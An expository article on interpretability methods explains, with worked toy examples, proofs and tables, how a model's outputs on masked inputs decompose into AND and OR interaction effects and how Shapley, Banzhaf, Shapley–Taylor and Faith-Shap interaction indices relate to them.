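# Decomposing a model's output into sparse AND and OR interaction effects

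## Masked inputs and the function to be explained

A machine-learning model takes an input made of parts, such as the words of a film review, and returns an output, such as a score for how favourable the review is. Anyone who can run the model can hide some of the parts and see how the output changes. After doing this for every possible selection of parts, one can write each output exactly as a sum of effects, each belonging to a group of parts. An AND effect counts only when the whole group is present, while an OR effect counts when at least one member is present. The technique belongs to interpretability research, which studies why trained models produce the outputs they do, and much of its mathematics comes from cooperative game theory.

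### Why one score per feature is not enough

Most explanations of a single prediction give each part of the input, or *feature*, one number for its importance. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method of this kind. Its numbers are shares that add up to the part of the output that the features account for.

Giving each feature a single score can mislead when the effect of one feature depends on which others are present. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentiment classifier reading "Her acting never fails to impress". Both "never" and "fails" usually count against a film, but here they cancel. Methods with one score per word credit each of them with positive sentiment. This isn't exactly an error, because masking "never" alone leaves "Her acting fails to impress", which lowers the classifier's score.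 But the two word scores don't show that each word's credit depends on the other word being present. Someone who added them up would expect the review to lose both credits if both words were masked, even though the remaining text ("Her acting … to impress") has nothing negative in it.

A word's single score can have the opposite sign to the word's own effect. In a sentiment model from *Explaining Explanations* (2020), "nonprofessional" is negative by itself, but its overall score is positive because the surrounding words outweigh it.

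*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where scores for individual words were misleading. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, was given a version of the trolley problem (whether to pull a lever and divert a runaway trolley) without the moral dilemma, so that one answer was clearly right. The model gave that answer 8% of the time. SHAP identified individual occurrences of "trolley" as important, but replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. A search for interactions identified four words acting together, namely two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms nearly eliminated the failures. The comparison is slightly uneven because changing four words disturbs a prompt more than changing one or two, but the search did identify which four to change.

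Redundant features cause a different failure, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) illustrate in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* with the expression "1 OR 1". Its value is 1 and stays 1 when either input is hidden on its own, so both inputs look irrelevant and nothing is left to explain the answer. Hiding one feature at a time cannot detect a pair in which either feature alone is enough to produce the output. They therefore consider every subset of the features.

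### Masked inputs and v(S)

Let N be the set of n features. A *masked input* is the original input with some features replaced by neutral values, such as a padding token for a word, a zero vector for a word's internal representation, or an average value for a column in a table. For any subset S of N, the *value function* v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are left unmasked. So v(N) is the output on the original input, and v(∅) is the output when every feature is masked. Most of the literature uses this convention, but Kang and colleagues let S be the set of masked words.

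The output must be a single number. For a classifier, it is usually the raw score of one class before conversion to probabilities, or the log odds of that class, log(p/(1 − p)). For a model that writes text, Kang and colleagues use a measure of how probable the original answer remains under the masked prompt. The choice of stand-in and output scale both affect which interactions are found.

Each feature is either kept or masked, so n features give 2ⁿ masked inputs. The six words of the sentence about acting give 64. Ten features give 1,024, which is easy to run, but twenty give more than a million, which usually isn't easy for a large model. Studies that use every masked input therefore keep n small by choosing what counts as a feature. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, picked ten words or phrases from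 each prompt by hand. For images, they divided an early layer of the network into 25 blocks and took the ten with the largest average activation. The other fifteen blocks stayed unmasked in every run, so an interaction between one of them and a chosen block cannot show up as an interaction.

### A three-word example

A toy model with three input words, a, b and c, adds 2 to its output if a and b are both present, and adds 3 if at least one of b and c is present. Its output is v = 2·(a AND b) + 3·(b OR c).

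| Unmasked words | From a AND b | From b OR c | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| c | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| a, b | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| a, c | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| b, c | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| a, b, c | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Someone explaining a real model sees only the first and last columns. A method succeeds if it can recover the rule from those eight numbers.

Scores for single words can't capture how these words affect the output. Masking one word of the full input lowers the output by 2 for a, by 2 for b, and by 0 for c, which makes c look useless. Restoring one word to the fully masked input raises the output by 0 for a and by 3 for either b or c, which makes a look useless instead. No other choice of three scores would predict every output by addition, because b and c would each have to be worth 3, giving 6 together, while v(bc) is only 3.

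### When two features interact

The standard measure of interaction between two features a and b is

v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅).

The measure is what a adds when b is present, v(ab) − v(b), minus what a adds when b is absent, v(a) − v(∅). Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) point out in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that it is zero when the features don't interact, since adding one then has the same influence with or without the other. They suggest using this to check a model. In sentiment analysis, "not" ought to interact with the "good" or "bad" it modifies, and if no such interaction is detectable, the network needs fixing.

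In the toy model, a and b give 5 − 0 − 3 + 0 = 2, which is the AND bonus. The pair a and c gives 3 − 0 − 3 + 0 = 0, and the pair b and c gives 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3. The last value is negative because b and c do the same job, so adding one when the other is already present changes nothing. The expression "1 OR 1" has the same structure. Štrumbelj and Kononenko put the chance of a 1 at 3/4 when both values are hidden. Revealing either value or both raises it by 1/4, so the interaction is −1/4. A negative interaction can also come from two words working against each other, though b and c don't do so in this rule. The number alone can't distinguish redundancy from conflict, which is a large part of the case for having OR effects as well as AND effects.

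*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) illustrates AND and OR interactions with two sentences. In "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" mean "calm down" only together, so masking any of them removes the effect. In "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to make the verdict negative, so the effect disappears only when both are masked.

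The formula above uses four measurements made with all other features masked. Dhamdhere and colleagues define the interaction more generally, with any set of other features left unmasked. With c unmasked throughout, the interaction of a and b is v(abc) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(c) = 5 − 3 − 3 + 3, again 2. The interaction never depends on the other unmasked features in this toy model, but it usually does in a real network, which then has effects that belong to three or more features at once.

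Measuring only how much a whole group is worth beyond its members taken singly adds together positive and negative effects, which can cancel. For a, b and c, this measure is 5 − 0 − 3 − 3 = −1, which matches nothing in the rule because it is the sum of the +2 from a and b and the −3 from b and c. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*, encountered this cancellation when they measured the joint effect of runs of words in a sentence. They split each run into smaller coalitions in two ways, one to bring out the positive effects and one to bring out the negative. The decompositions into AND and OR effects instead keep a separate number for every subset.

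### Order, sparsity and salience

An *interaction effect* is a number assigned to a set of features and added to the output whenever the unmasked features trigger that set. The *order* of an interaction is the number of features in its set, so "take it easy" has order three.

There are as many possible sets as there are masked inputs. Replacing 1,024 outputs with 1,024 AND effects, or with 2,048 AND and OR effects, makes the model easier to understand only if nearly all the effects are close to zero, in which case the explanation is *sparse*. An interaction is *salient* when its absolute effect exceeds a stated threshold. A count of salient interactions means little without that threshold. Zhang, Ren and Lou set theirs at 2% of the average distance between the model's output on the full input and its output with everything masked.

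By that standard, they found few salient effects. Their image classifiers and language models had ten features per input, giving 2,048 possible AND and OR effects, and their classifier of 3D shapes had nine, giving 1,024. Averaged over inputs, the number of salient effects ranged from 10.2 for the sparsest model to 79.1 for the least sparse. Some of that brevity comes from the procedure, which searches for the shortest explanation that reproduces the outputs within a small tolerance, although such a search isn't guaranteed to find a short one.

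### What such an explanation describes

The effects are specific to one input. Ren, Li and colleagues, in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, give the example of the pixels that cover a cat's head. Those pixels may have a large joint effect in that picture, but the pixels in the same positions in a picture of a bus probably have none. To say anything about a model in general, researchers have to compute the effects for many inputs and compare them.

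The effects also describe only how outputs depend on inputs. Much interpretability work looks inside the network for single neurons with a recognisable role or for *circuits*, small groups of internal components that carry out a task together. Masking doesn't require access to these components, so Butler and colleagues could use it on GPT-4o mini, whose internals OpenAI does not publish. But it doesn't reveal the mechanism, because two networks built quite differently will have identical interactions if they give the same output on every masked input.

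Ren and colleagues go further, holding that their sum of effects encodes the same logic as the network because the two match on all 2ⁿ masked inputs. The match isn't enough to show this, since any list of 2ⁿ numbers, even a random one, has such a decomposition. Sparsity is better evidence, because the decomposition of a random list would not be sparse. Ren and colleagues sensibly add that the causal relations they describe hold between the model's input and its output and need not exist in the world the data came from. Zhang, Ren and Lou more cautiously call the interactions a projection of whatever patterns the network has, and grant that the result is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

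### Where the idea comes from

Cooperative game theory studies groups of players who can form coalitions. A *characteristic function* gives the amount that each possible coalition can earn. In *A value for n-person games* (1953), Lloyd Shapley used three axioms to derive a unique measure of what taking part in such a game is worth to each player, now called the Shapley value. Harsanyi (1963), in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*, worked with what game theorists now call the Harsanyi dividend, the surplus a coalition creates beyond what its smaller sub-coalitions create. For two players who earn nothing by staying out, the dividend is v(12) − v(1) − v(2), which is the same as the interaction formula. The Shapley value gives each player half of this dividend; as the game theorist Sergiu Hart puts it, the value "divides the surplus equally".

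This applies to machine learning with only a change of names. The features are the players, the unmasked features form a coalition, and v(S) is the coalition's earnings. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it in 2010 to eight kinds of classifier, including a small neural network. They defined an interaction for every subset of features, using the same formula as Harsanyi's dividend, and then divided each interaction equally among the features in its subset to get a single score per feature. They left showing users the most important interactions themselves to later work.

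Others took up this idea over the following decade. Dhamdhere and colleagues, at Google, divided a prediction among groups of features up to a chosen size. Zhang, Xie and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, treated the words of a sentence as players. In 2023 Ren and colleagues, from the same university, explained a neural network using the Harsanyi dividend of each subset of inputs, without splitting the dividends among individual inputs, and Li and Zhang added the OR effects. A group centred on Berkeley separately developed SPEX to find interactions in inputs of about a thousand features, which have far too many possible masks to run the model on each one.

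Later papers have used Li and Zhang's procedure to study other questions about models. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) applied it to supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on example answers. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) used it to study why rewording a prompt changes the answer, and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) used it to study how a network changes when some of its parameters are deleted.

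## AND interactions and OR interactions

A sum of AND effects, a sum of OR effects, or a sum that mixes the two can exactly reproduce the eight outputs of the three-word model. These sums differ in their number of terms, and only a mixed sum can match the rule behind the outputs, 2·(a AND b) + 3·(b OR c).

### The AND effect

The AND effect of a set S is what remains of v(S) after subtracting everything that the smaller sets inside S already account for. For a single word a, it is v(a) − v(∅), the change from revealing that word in a fully masked input. For two words, it is the interaction formula from the previous section, v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅). For three words, it is

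v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(∅).

The general formula runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself:

I(S) = Σ over T⊆S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T).

Here |S| is the number of features in S. An output enters with a plus sign if T lacks an even number of the features in S, and with a minus sign if it lacks an odd number. For the empty set, the formula gives I(∅) = v(∅), a constant that belongs to every output. (The technical note by Li and Zhang has v(S) inside the sum where the other papers have v(T). This must be a misprint, because it would make every effect except I(∅) zero.)

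In the toy model, I(b) and I(c) are both 3. As found earlier, I(ab) is 2 and I(bc) is −3. The other interactions are zero, including I(abc) = 5 − 5 − 3 − 3 + 0 + 3 + 3 − 0 = 0.

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real language model. In one prompt, the words "strong" and "spatial" have an AND effect of 0.87 on the log odds that the next word is "variation". This effect alone multiplies the odds by about 2.4.

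### Exact reconstruction and uniqueness

An AND effect applies to a masked input when the unmasked features include its whole set. Exact reconstruction therefore requires, for every set T of unmasked features,

v(T) = Σ over S⊆T of I(S).

Exactly one list of effects meets this requirement, and one can build it up by size. With everything masked, only the empty set's effect applies, so I(∅) must equal v(∅). Now suppose that the effects of all sets with fewer than k features are already fixed, and take any set S with k features. The equation for v(S) then has a single unknown:

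I(S) = v(S) − Σ over R⊊S of I(R),

where R runs over the subsets of S other than S itself. Each step has one solution, so there can't be a second list. The list also reconstructs every output, because each step makes one more equation true without disturbing the earlier ones.

We now show by induction on the size of S that this recipe gives the formula with alternating signs. The formula holds for the empty set. We assume it holds for every set smaller than S and substitute it for each I(R) above. For any proper subset T of S, the terms containing v(T) come from the sets R that contain T and are proper subsets of S. Each such R contributes −(−1)^(|R|−|T|) to the coefficient of v(T).

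Let d be the number of features in S but not in T. If S is counted among the sets R, there is one R for each subset of these d features. Adding or removing one fixed feature pairs each even-sized subset with an odd-sized one, so the signs (−1)^(|R|−|T|) sum to zero. Leaving out S removes the term (−1)^d, so the remaining signs sum to −(−1)^d. The minus sign in front turns this into (−1)^d, which is the coefficient of v(T) in the formula. This completes the induction.

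Ren and colleagues prove reconstruction by exchanging the order of two sums, and uniqueness by an induction like this one. They correctly conclude that the Harsanyi dividend is the only metric that satisfies their faithfulness requirement, but that requirement already assumes that an effect applies only when its whole set is present. A different trigger rule has its own unique list of effects, and the proof gives no reason to prefer one rule over the other.

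Some of the same researchers were more cautious in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023), where they warn that I(S) could be just a mathematical transformation that makes the effects add up to the model's output. They therefore look for other evidence, such as whether the same effects recur in other inputs and in separately trained networks.

### What the axioms mean

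Ren and colleagues also prove that the AND effect satisfies seven axioms from game theory. The four best known are efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry.

Efficiency means that all the effects, including the constant, add up to v(N), the output on the original input. It is much weaker than exact reconstruction, which requires the effects to reproduce the output on all 2ⁿ masked inputs, not just this one. Scores for single features can also satisfy efficiency.

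Linearity means that if one model's output on every masked input is the sum of two other models' outputs, each of its effects is the sum of their corresponding effects. One can therefore split v into two parts, decompose each separately and add the results, as every mixture of AND and OR effects requires.

A dummy feature changes the output by the same amount whatever else is unmasked. The axiom gives it no interactions with other features, because the outputs in the formula form pairs that differ only in whether the dummy is unmasked. Every pair contributes the same change, and the alternating signs make these changes cancel. The dummy's effect on its own can still be large, but the version of the axiom printed by Ren and colleagues, taken literally, would make that effect zero too. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this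 by applying the axiom only to sets that contain at least one other feature.

The symmetry property means that two features have equal effects in combination with any given set of other features if swapping one for the other never changes the output. For example, the words b and c are interchangeable in a model that computes only 3·(b OR c), and each has an AND effect of 3.

Two of the remaining axioms help interpret the interaction effects. According to the recursive axiom, I(abc) is the interaction of a and b with c unmasked, minus their interaction with c masked. In the toy model both are 2, so I(abc) is zero. A third-order effect therefore measures how much a third feature changes the interaction between two others. If a model outputs some amount when all of T is present and zero otherwise, the interaction distribution axiom assigns that amount to T and zero to every other set. Together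 with linearity, this means that the decomposition of a model built only from AND rules recovers those rules exactly.

The axioms, like exact reconstruction, hold for any list of 2ⁿ numbers, so they are not evidence that a particular network contains patterns of this kind. Ren and colleagues nevertheless take them as a sign that the effects are trustworthy.

### The OR effect

An OR effect applies when at least one feature in its set is unmasked. The reconstruction requirement becomes

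v(T) = I_OR(∅) + Σ over all S that share a feature with T of I_OR(S).

Li and Zhang state that this requirement, too, has exactly one solution. It is I_OR(∅) = v(∅) and, for every other set,

I_OR(S) = − Σ over L⊆S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v(N∖L).

N∖L means all the features except those in L, so L is now the set of masked features. For a single word a, the formula gives v(N) − v(N∖a), which is how much the output drops when only a is masked. For a and b in the toy model, it gives −(v(abc) − v(bc) − v(ac) + v(c)) = −(5 − 3 − 3 + 3) = −2.

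The earlier drops from masking one word of the full input (2, 2 and 0) are the single-word OR effects, and the rises from restoring one word to the blank input (0, 3 and 3) are the single-word AND effects. The two sets of scores seemed to conflict because each is the first-order part of a different decomposition.

An AND effect of order k depends only on the model's outputs for inputs with at most k features unmasked, while an OR effect of order k depends only on its outputs for inputs with at most k features masked. Low-order AND effects therefore depend on how the model responds to almost blank inputs.

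### Swapping masked and unmasked

One can derive the OR formula by applying the AND decomposition to masked features instead of unmasked ones. Let w(M) = v(N∖M) be the model's output when the features in M are masked. The AND decomposition of w gives effects J(S), each of which applies when every feature in S is masked. When all features are masked, all of the J(S) apply, and their sum is w(N) = v(∅).

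J(S) applies only when every feature in S is masked, so unmasking some features removes the effects of exactly those sets that contain at least one of them. The output is therefore v(∅) minus the sum of J(S) over those sets. This is the OR reconstruction rule with I_OR(S) = −J(S), and writing out J(S) gives the OR formula. Since the effects J(S) are unique, the OR effects are too.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues describe this as swapping the input and the baseline, as does *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. The blank text becomes the input to explain, and the real words become its mask. To simplify the derivation, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) assumes that v splits equally into an AND part and an OR part, but the argument above works for any function.

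When papers call the OR interaction "a special kind of AND interaction", readers can easily miss the minus sign that relates the two. Suppose a film review's score drops by 2 if "boring" or "disappointing" is present, and drops no further if both are. The AND effect of both words being absent is then +2, because the score recovers only when both are removed. The OR effect of the two words is the negative of this, −2.

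Ren, Zhang and colleagues extend a proof that AND effects are sparse to cover OR effects too, by swapping masked and unmasked input variables. The proof makes assumptions about how the output changes under masking, and these would also have to hold after the swap.

### The running example in full

The same eight outputs have these three exact explanations:

| Set | AND effects alone | OR effects alone | Mixture |
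|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| b | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| c | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 2 | −2 | AND 2 |
| a, c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b, c | −3 | 3 | OR 3 |
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of non-zero effects | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute effects | 11 | 9 | 5 |

When only b is unmasked, the only AND effect that applies is 3 for b. The OR list gives 2 for b, −2 for the pair a and b, and 3 for the pair b and c, which sum to 3. In the mixture, only the OR effect applies, and it is also 3. All three lists also match the model equally well on the other seven masked inputs.

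Each pure list represents one half of the rule with a single term and needs three terms for the other half. The AND list has one term for the bonus of 2 for a AND b, but it writes 3·(b OR c) as 3 for b, 3 for c and −3 for b AND c. The OR list has one term for the 3 for b OR c, but it writes 2·(a AND b) as 2 for a, 2 for b and −2 for a OR b.

A non-zero effect is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. Ren, Zhang and colleagues say that a non-zero AND effect means the network as a whole "must equivalently encode an AND relationship" among the features involved. But the toy rule has no AND between b and c, and the AND list still has an effect of −3 for them. The OR list describes the same model without any AND effects.

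A mixture is obtained by splitting the output on every masked input into two parts, v = v_AND + v_OR, and applying the AND formula to the first part and the OR formula to the second. The mixture in the table comes from putting 2·(a AND b) in the first part and 3·(b OR c) in the second. Without knowing the rule, one has to search for a good split. An equal split produces all the effects from both pure lists at half their size, giving eight non-zero effects whose absolute values sum to 10. Allowing both kinds of effect therefore shortens the explanation only if the split is good.

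Papers treat the constant v(∅) differently. Li and Zhang give each part its own constant, as does *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) in its theorem for OR effects. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) assigns all of v(∅) to the AND part, and Lou and colleagues keep it as a separate bias term. The choice doesn't change the effects of any nonempty set, provided that v_AND and v_OR differ between papers only by a constant.

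### Turning OR into AND

The table's pattern is a case of inclusion and exclusion, the counting rule for overlapping groups. Let each letter stand for 1 when its word is unmasked and 0 when it is masked. An AND is then a product, such as b·c. An OR is 0 only when every word is masked, so

b OR c = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − c) = b + c − b·c.

For three words, the same step gives

a OR b OR c = a + b + c − a·b − a·c − b·c + a·b·c.

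With m words, we multiply out m brackets. Each product takes either the 1 or the letter from every bracket, so there is one product for each subset of the words. The product of all the 1s cancels the 1 at the front. That leaves 2^m − 1 AND terms, with a plus sign for subsets of odd size and a minus sign for subsets of even size.

An OR effect over m features takes 2^m − 1 terms to write using AND effects alone. If any one of five interchangeable adjectives is enough to add 3 to a score, a single OR effect describes this, but using only AND effects takes 31 terms of size 3, with an absolute sum of 93. With ten adjectives, it takes 1,023 terms. Swapping the masked and unmasked states shows that one AND effect over m features likewise becomes 2^m − 1 OR terms. A model that contains both kinds of rule can therefore look far from sparse when only one kind of effect is allowed.

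Rearranging the two-word case gives an identity that affects every mixture:

(a AND b) + (a OR b) = a + b.

If neither word is present, both sides are 0. If one word is present, the left side is 0 + 1, and if both are, it is 1 + 1. A model that adds 1 for each of two words, with no interaction between them, therefore has a second exact description, in which the words have an AND effect of 1 and an OR effect of 1. Each description has two terms whose absolute values sum to 2, so minimizing that sum does not favor the description without interactions.

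The AND list and the OR list are each unique, but a mixture of the two is not, because it has about twice as many effects as there are outputs to determine them.

### What a negative AND effect means

The −3 for b and c comes from redundancy, but a negative AND effect can also occur when one feature cancels another. Suppose a model gives "good" a score of 2, and "not" removes that score without adding anything. The AND effect of the pair is 0 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −2. If "great" replaces "not", and the model gives a score of 2 to either word alone or both together, the effect is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0, which is also −2.

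*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives a similar pair of cases with numerical inputs. Each model takes two numbers between 0 and 1, and a hidden number is replaced with random draws, which exceed 0.5 half the time. The first model returns 1 if either number exceeds 0.5, and both do in the input being explained. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. The second model returns 1 only if both numbers exceed 0.5, and only the first does in its input. The interaction is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25, which is also −0.25. In the first case the numbers substitute for each other, while in the second the low number prevents the high one from raising the output.

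The effects of the single features distinguish the two cases. Revealing the second number alone raises the average output by 0.25 in the first model and lowers it by 0.25 in the second. Likewise, by itself, "great" has an effect of 2 and "not" has no effect.

Oh tested how much this helps on random forests, boosted trees and small neural networks trained on data with known rules. The first method used a feature's own effect and its pairwise Shapley interaction value, which averages the pair formula over contexts. It never correctly identified substitution or switching off, but this makes it look worse than necessary, because guessing between the two would sometimes have been right. Adding the sign of the partner's own effect raised accuracy to about 0.99 for substitution and 0.75 for switching off, but this requires knowing which feature is the partner. Oh's own method doesn't require this,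 since it checks whether all the remaining features together can replace what the feature contributes. Its accuracy was 0.74 for substitution and 0.76 for switching off.

Mixing AND and OR effects also helps to separate the two cases. For "good" and "great", a single OR effect of 2 replaces the whole AND list (2, 2 and −2). For "good" and "not", AND effects alone give 2 for "good" and −2 for the pair, OR effects alone give −2 for "not" and 2 for the pair, and no mixture has an absolute sum below the 4 that each of these lists has. But the OR list contains a positive effect for the pair, even though the two words are not substitutes. Lou and colleagues interpret OR interactions as redundant or substitutable evidence, which can be wrong unless one also looks at the effects of the single words.

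Even for redundant features, the sign of the AND effect depends on whether they raise or lower the output. If "boring" and "disappointing" each lower a score by 2, and both together also lower it by 2, their AND effect is −2 + 2 + 2 = +2. The sign also depends on how many features interact. Three interchangeable words that each raise the score have negative effects in pairs and a positive effect as a triple, as the expansion of a OR b OR c shows.

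In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, the handle, front wheel and front frame of a motorbike usually have a negative joint effect on the output of PointNet, a network that classifies 3D shapes. This means that the output with all three present is lower than expected from the effects of the single parts and pairs. It doesn't show that the three parts make the object look less like a motorbike to the network. Finding out why the output is lower also requires looking at the effects of the single parts and pairs.

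## Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

The AND effect of a set depends only on the model's outputs for inputs that mask everything outside the set. But two words may interact differently when the rest of the sentence is visible. An interaction index therefore averages a set's joint effect over many choices of which other features to leave unmasked. Most of these indices come from game theory, and all are weighted sums of AND effects.

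### Averaging over contexts

Suppose one masks and unmasks the features in S while a fixed set T of other features, the *context*, stays unmasked. The joint effect of S in that context is

Δ(S | T) = Σ over L⊆S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v(T∪L).

For a single feature, this is the change in the output from unmasking it when T is already visible. For two features, it is the pair formula with T added to the visible features in every term. When T is empty, it is the AND effect I(S).

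Replacing each output by its sum of AND effects simplifies the expression. Any effect whose set lacks a feature of S cancels, since masking that feature doesn't change it. The effects that remain belong to sets made of S and some features of T:

Δ(S | T) = Σ over R⊆T of I(S∪R).

If the context is random, I(S∪R) counts in exactly those contexts that contain R. The average joint effect is therefore

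index(S) = Σ over R⊆N∖S of P(R⊆T) · I(S∪R).

So I(S) always has weight 1, and the rule for drawing contexts determines how much of each larger effect is added to it. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for a family of indices whose weights depend only on set sizes.

One way to draw a context T is to pick x between 0 and 1 and then unmask each remaining feature independently with probability x. P(R⊆T) is then the average of x^|R|. If x is uniform, this average is 1/(|R|+1), which gives the Shapley indices. If x is always 1/2, it is 1/2^|R|, which gives the Banzhaf indices.

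### The Shapley value

For single features and a uniform x, the formula becomes

φ(i) = Σ over all S containing i of I(S)/|S|.

The Shapley value of feature i is the sum of its shares of the AND effects, where each effect is split equally among the features in its set. The more familiar definition is the average change in the output when feature i is unmasked, with features unmasked one at a time in random order. The two definitions agree because an AND effect enters the output when the last feature in its set is unmasked, and each feature in the set is equally likely to be last.

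Four axioms determine the Shapley value: linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. Efficiency means that the n scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). If a model outputs some amount when all the features in S are present and zero otherwise, each feature in S gets an equal share of that amount, because the features in S are interchangeable, all others are dummies, and the scores must add up to the amount. Linearity extends this result to any sum of such models.

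The same argument applies to a model that computes a single OR, so the Shapley value also divides each OR effect equally among its members. The Shapley value is therefore the same for every exact decomposition of the output into AND and OR effects.

### Two indices without a cap on order

The *Shapley interaction index* extends the average to larger sets:

SII(S) = Σ over T⊇S of I(T)/(|T|−|S|+1).

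If S is treated as a single feature in the random order, its context is the set of features that come before it. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) credits Grabisch and Roubens (1999) with proving that only this index satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and a recursive axiom while agreeing with the Shapley value on single features. For a pair of features a and b, the recursive axiom requires the score to be a's Shapley value when b is always unmasked, minus its Shapley value when b is always masked. The index is meant to measure whether features help or hinder one another on average. Its scores can't be shares of the output, because the single-feature scores already add up to all of it.

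The *Banzhaf interaction index* gives all 2^(n−|S|) contexts equal weight:

BII(S) = Σ over T⊇S of I(T)/2^(|T|−|S|).

Like the Shapley interaction index, the Banzhaf interaction index satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and the recursive axiom, but on single features it equals the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of weighted voting. The Banzhaf value replaces efficiency with a merging rule. If we treat two features as a single unit, masking both or neither, the unit's score is the sum of their two scores. The Shapley value lacks this property. For example, in a model that adds 6 when a, b and c are all present, a and b have Shapley values of 2 each, but the merged feature has a value of 3 rather than 4. Up to sign, the Banzhaf interaction index of S is 2^|S| times the Fourier coefficient of S.

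### Three indices capped at a chosen order

An explanation limited to sets of at most k features must still account for the AND effects of larger sets. The three capped indices all satisfy linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency, where efficiency here means that the scores of all sets up to size k add up to v(N) − v(∅). For k = 1, all three reduce to the Shapley value. For larger k, these axioms do not determine a unique index, so each index needs a further rule.

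*k-SII* keeps the Shapley interaction index for sets of size k and adjusts the scores of smaller sets so that the total is right. For k = 2, each feature's score is its Shapley value minus half of its pair scores. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, call these scores n-Shapley values and define them for every order. The score of S contains each AND effect I(S∪R), where R has r features, with weight

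Σ from j=0 to k−|S| of C(r, j) · B_j/(r−j+1).

C(r, j) is the number of ways to choose j features from r, and the B_j are the Bernoulli numbers 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0 and so on. The paper's theorem gives a different binomial coefficient, which doesn't agree with the paper's own definition. When k = n, the scores are the AND effects. The scores are meant to offer a range of explanations, from the shortest to the complete one.

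The *Shapley–Taylor index* leaves every AND effect below order k as it is, and divides each effect of order k or more equally among the k-feature subsets of its set:

ST(S) = I(S) if |S| < k, and Σ over T⊇S of I(T)/C(|T|, k) if |S| = k.

Dhamdhere and colleagues call the additional rule the interaction distribution axiom. It forbids assigning any part of a large set's effect to a set smaller than k. The "Taylor" in "Shapley-Taylor" comes from the Taylor series, which approximates a function near one point. Scores for sets smaller than k correspond to the first terms of a series around the blank input, and scores for sets of size k correspond to its remainder.

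*Faith-Shap* is the best fit up to order k. It chooses the scores E(S) that minimise

Σ over T of μ(T) · (v(T) − Σ over S⊆T with |S|≤k of E(S))².

The weight μ(T) is proportional to (n−1)/(C(n, |T|)·|T|·(n−|T|)), which is largest for inputs that are nearly blank or nearly complete. For the blank and the full input the weight is infinite, so the fit has to match both exactly. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other weighting gives an index with all four axioms. The solution is

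E(S) = I(S) + (−1)^(k−|S|) · |S|/(k+|S|) · C(k, |S|) · Σ over T⊃S with |T|>k of [C(|T|−1, k)/C(|T|+k−1, k+|S|)] · I(T)

for nonempty S, and E(∅) = v(∅). The correction involves only AND effects above the cap. Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, use the fact that its weights depend only on the sizes of S and T to speed up the exact calculation. For 20 features it takes under ten seconds, once one has the million or so outputs.

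### Comparing them on one three-way effect

A model that outputs v = 6·(a AND b AND c) has one AND effect, of order three, but the capped indices can use only single features and pairs.

| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | Sum of singles | Sum of singles and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 2 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| k-SII | −1 | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
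| Faith-Shap | −1 | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Each of the three capped indices adds up to 6, as efficiency requires. The Shapley interaction index adds up to 6 only if the pairs are left out, and the Banzhaf scores don't add up to 6 with or without them.

By symmetry, Faith-Shap gives every single feature the same score s and every pair the same score p. Matching the full input requires 3s + 3p = 6, so p = 2 − s. The fit predicts s with one feature unmasked and 2s + p = s + 2 with two, but the model outputs 0 in both cases. These six inputs have equal weight, so Faith-Shap minimises s² + (s + 2)², which gives s = −1 and p = 3. The fit is then wrong by 1 on each of the six inputs. The Shapley–Taylor scores are exact with one feature unmasked and wrong by 2 with two, so their total squared error is twice as large.

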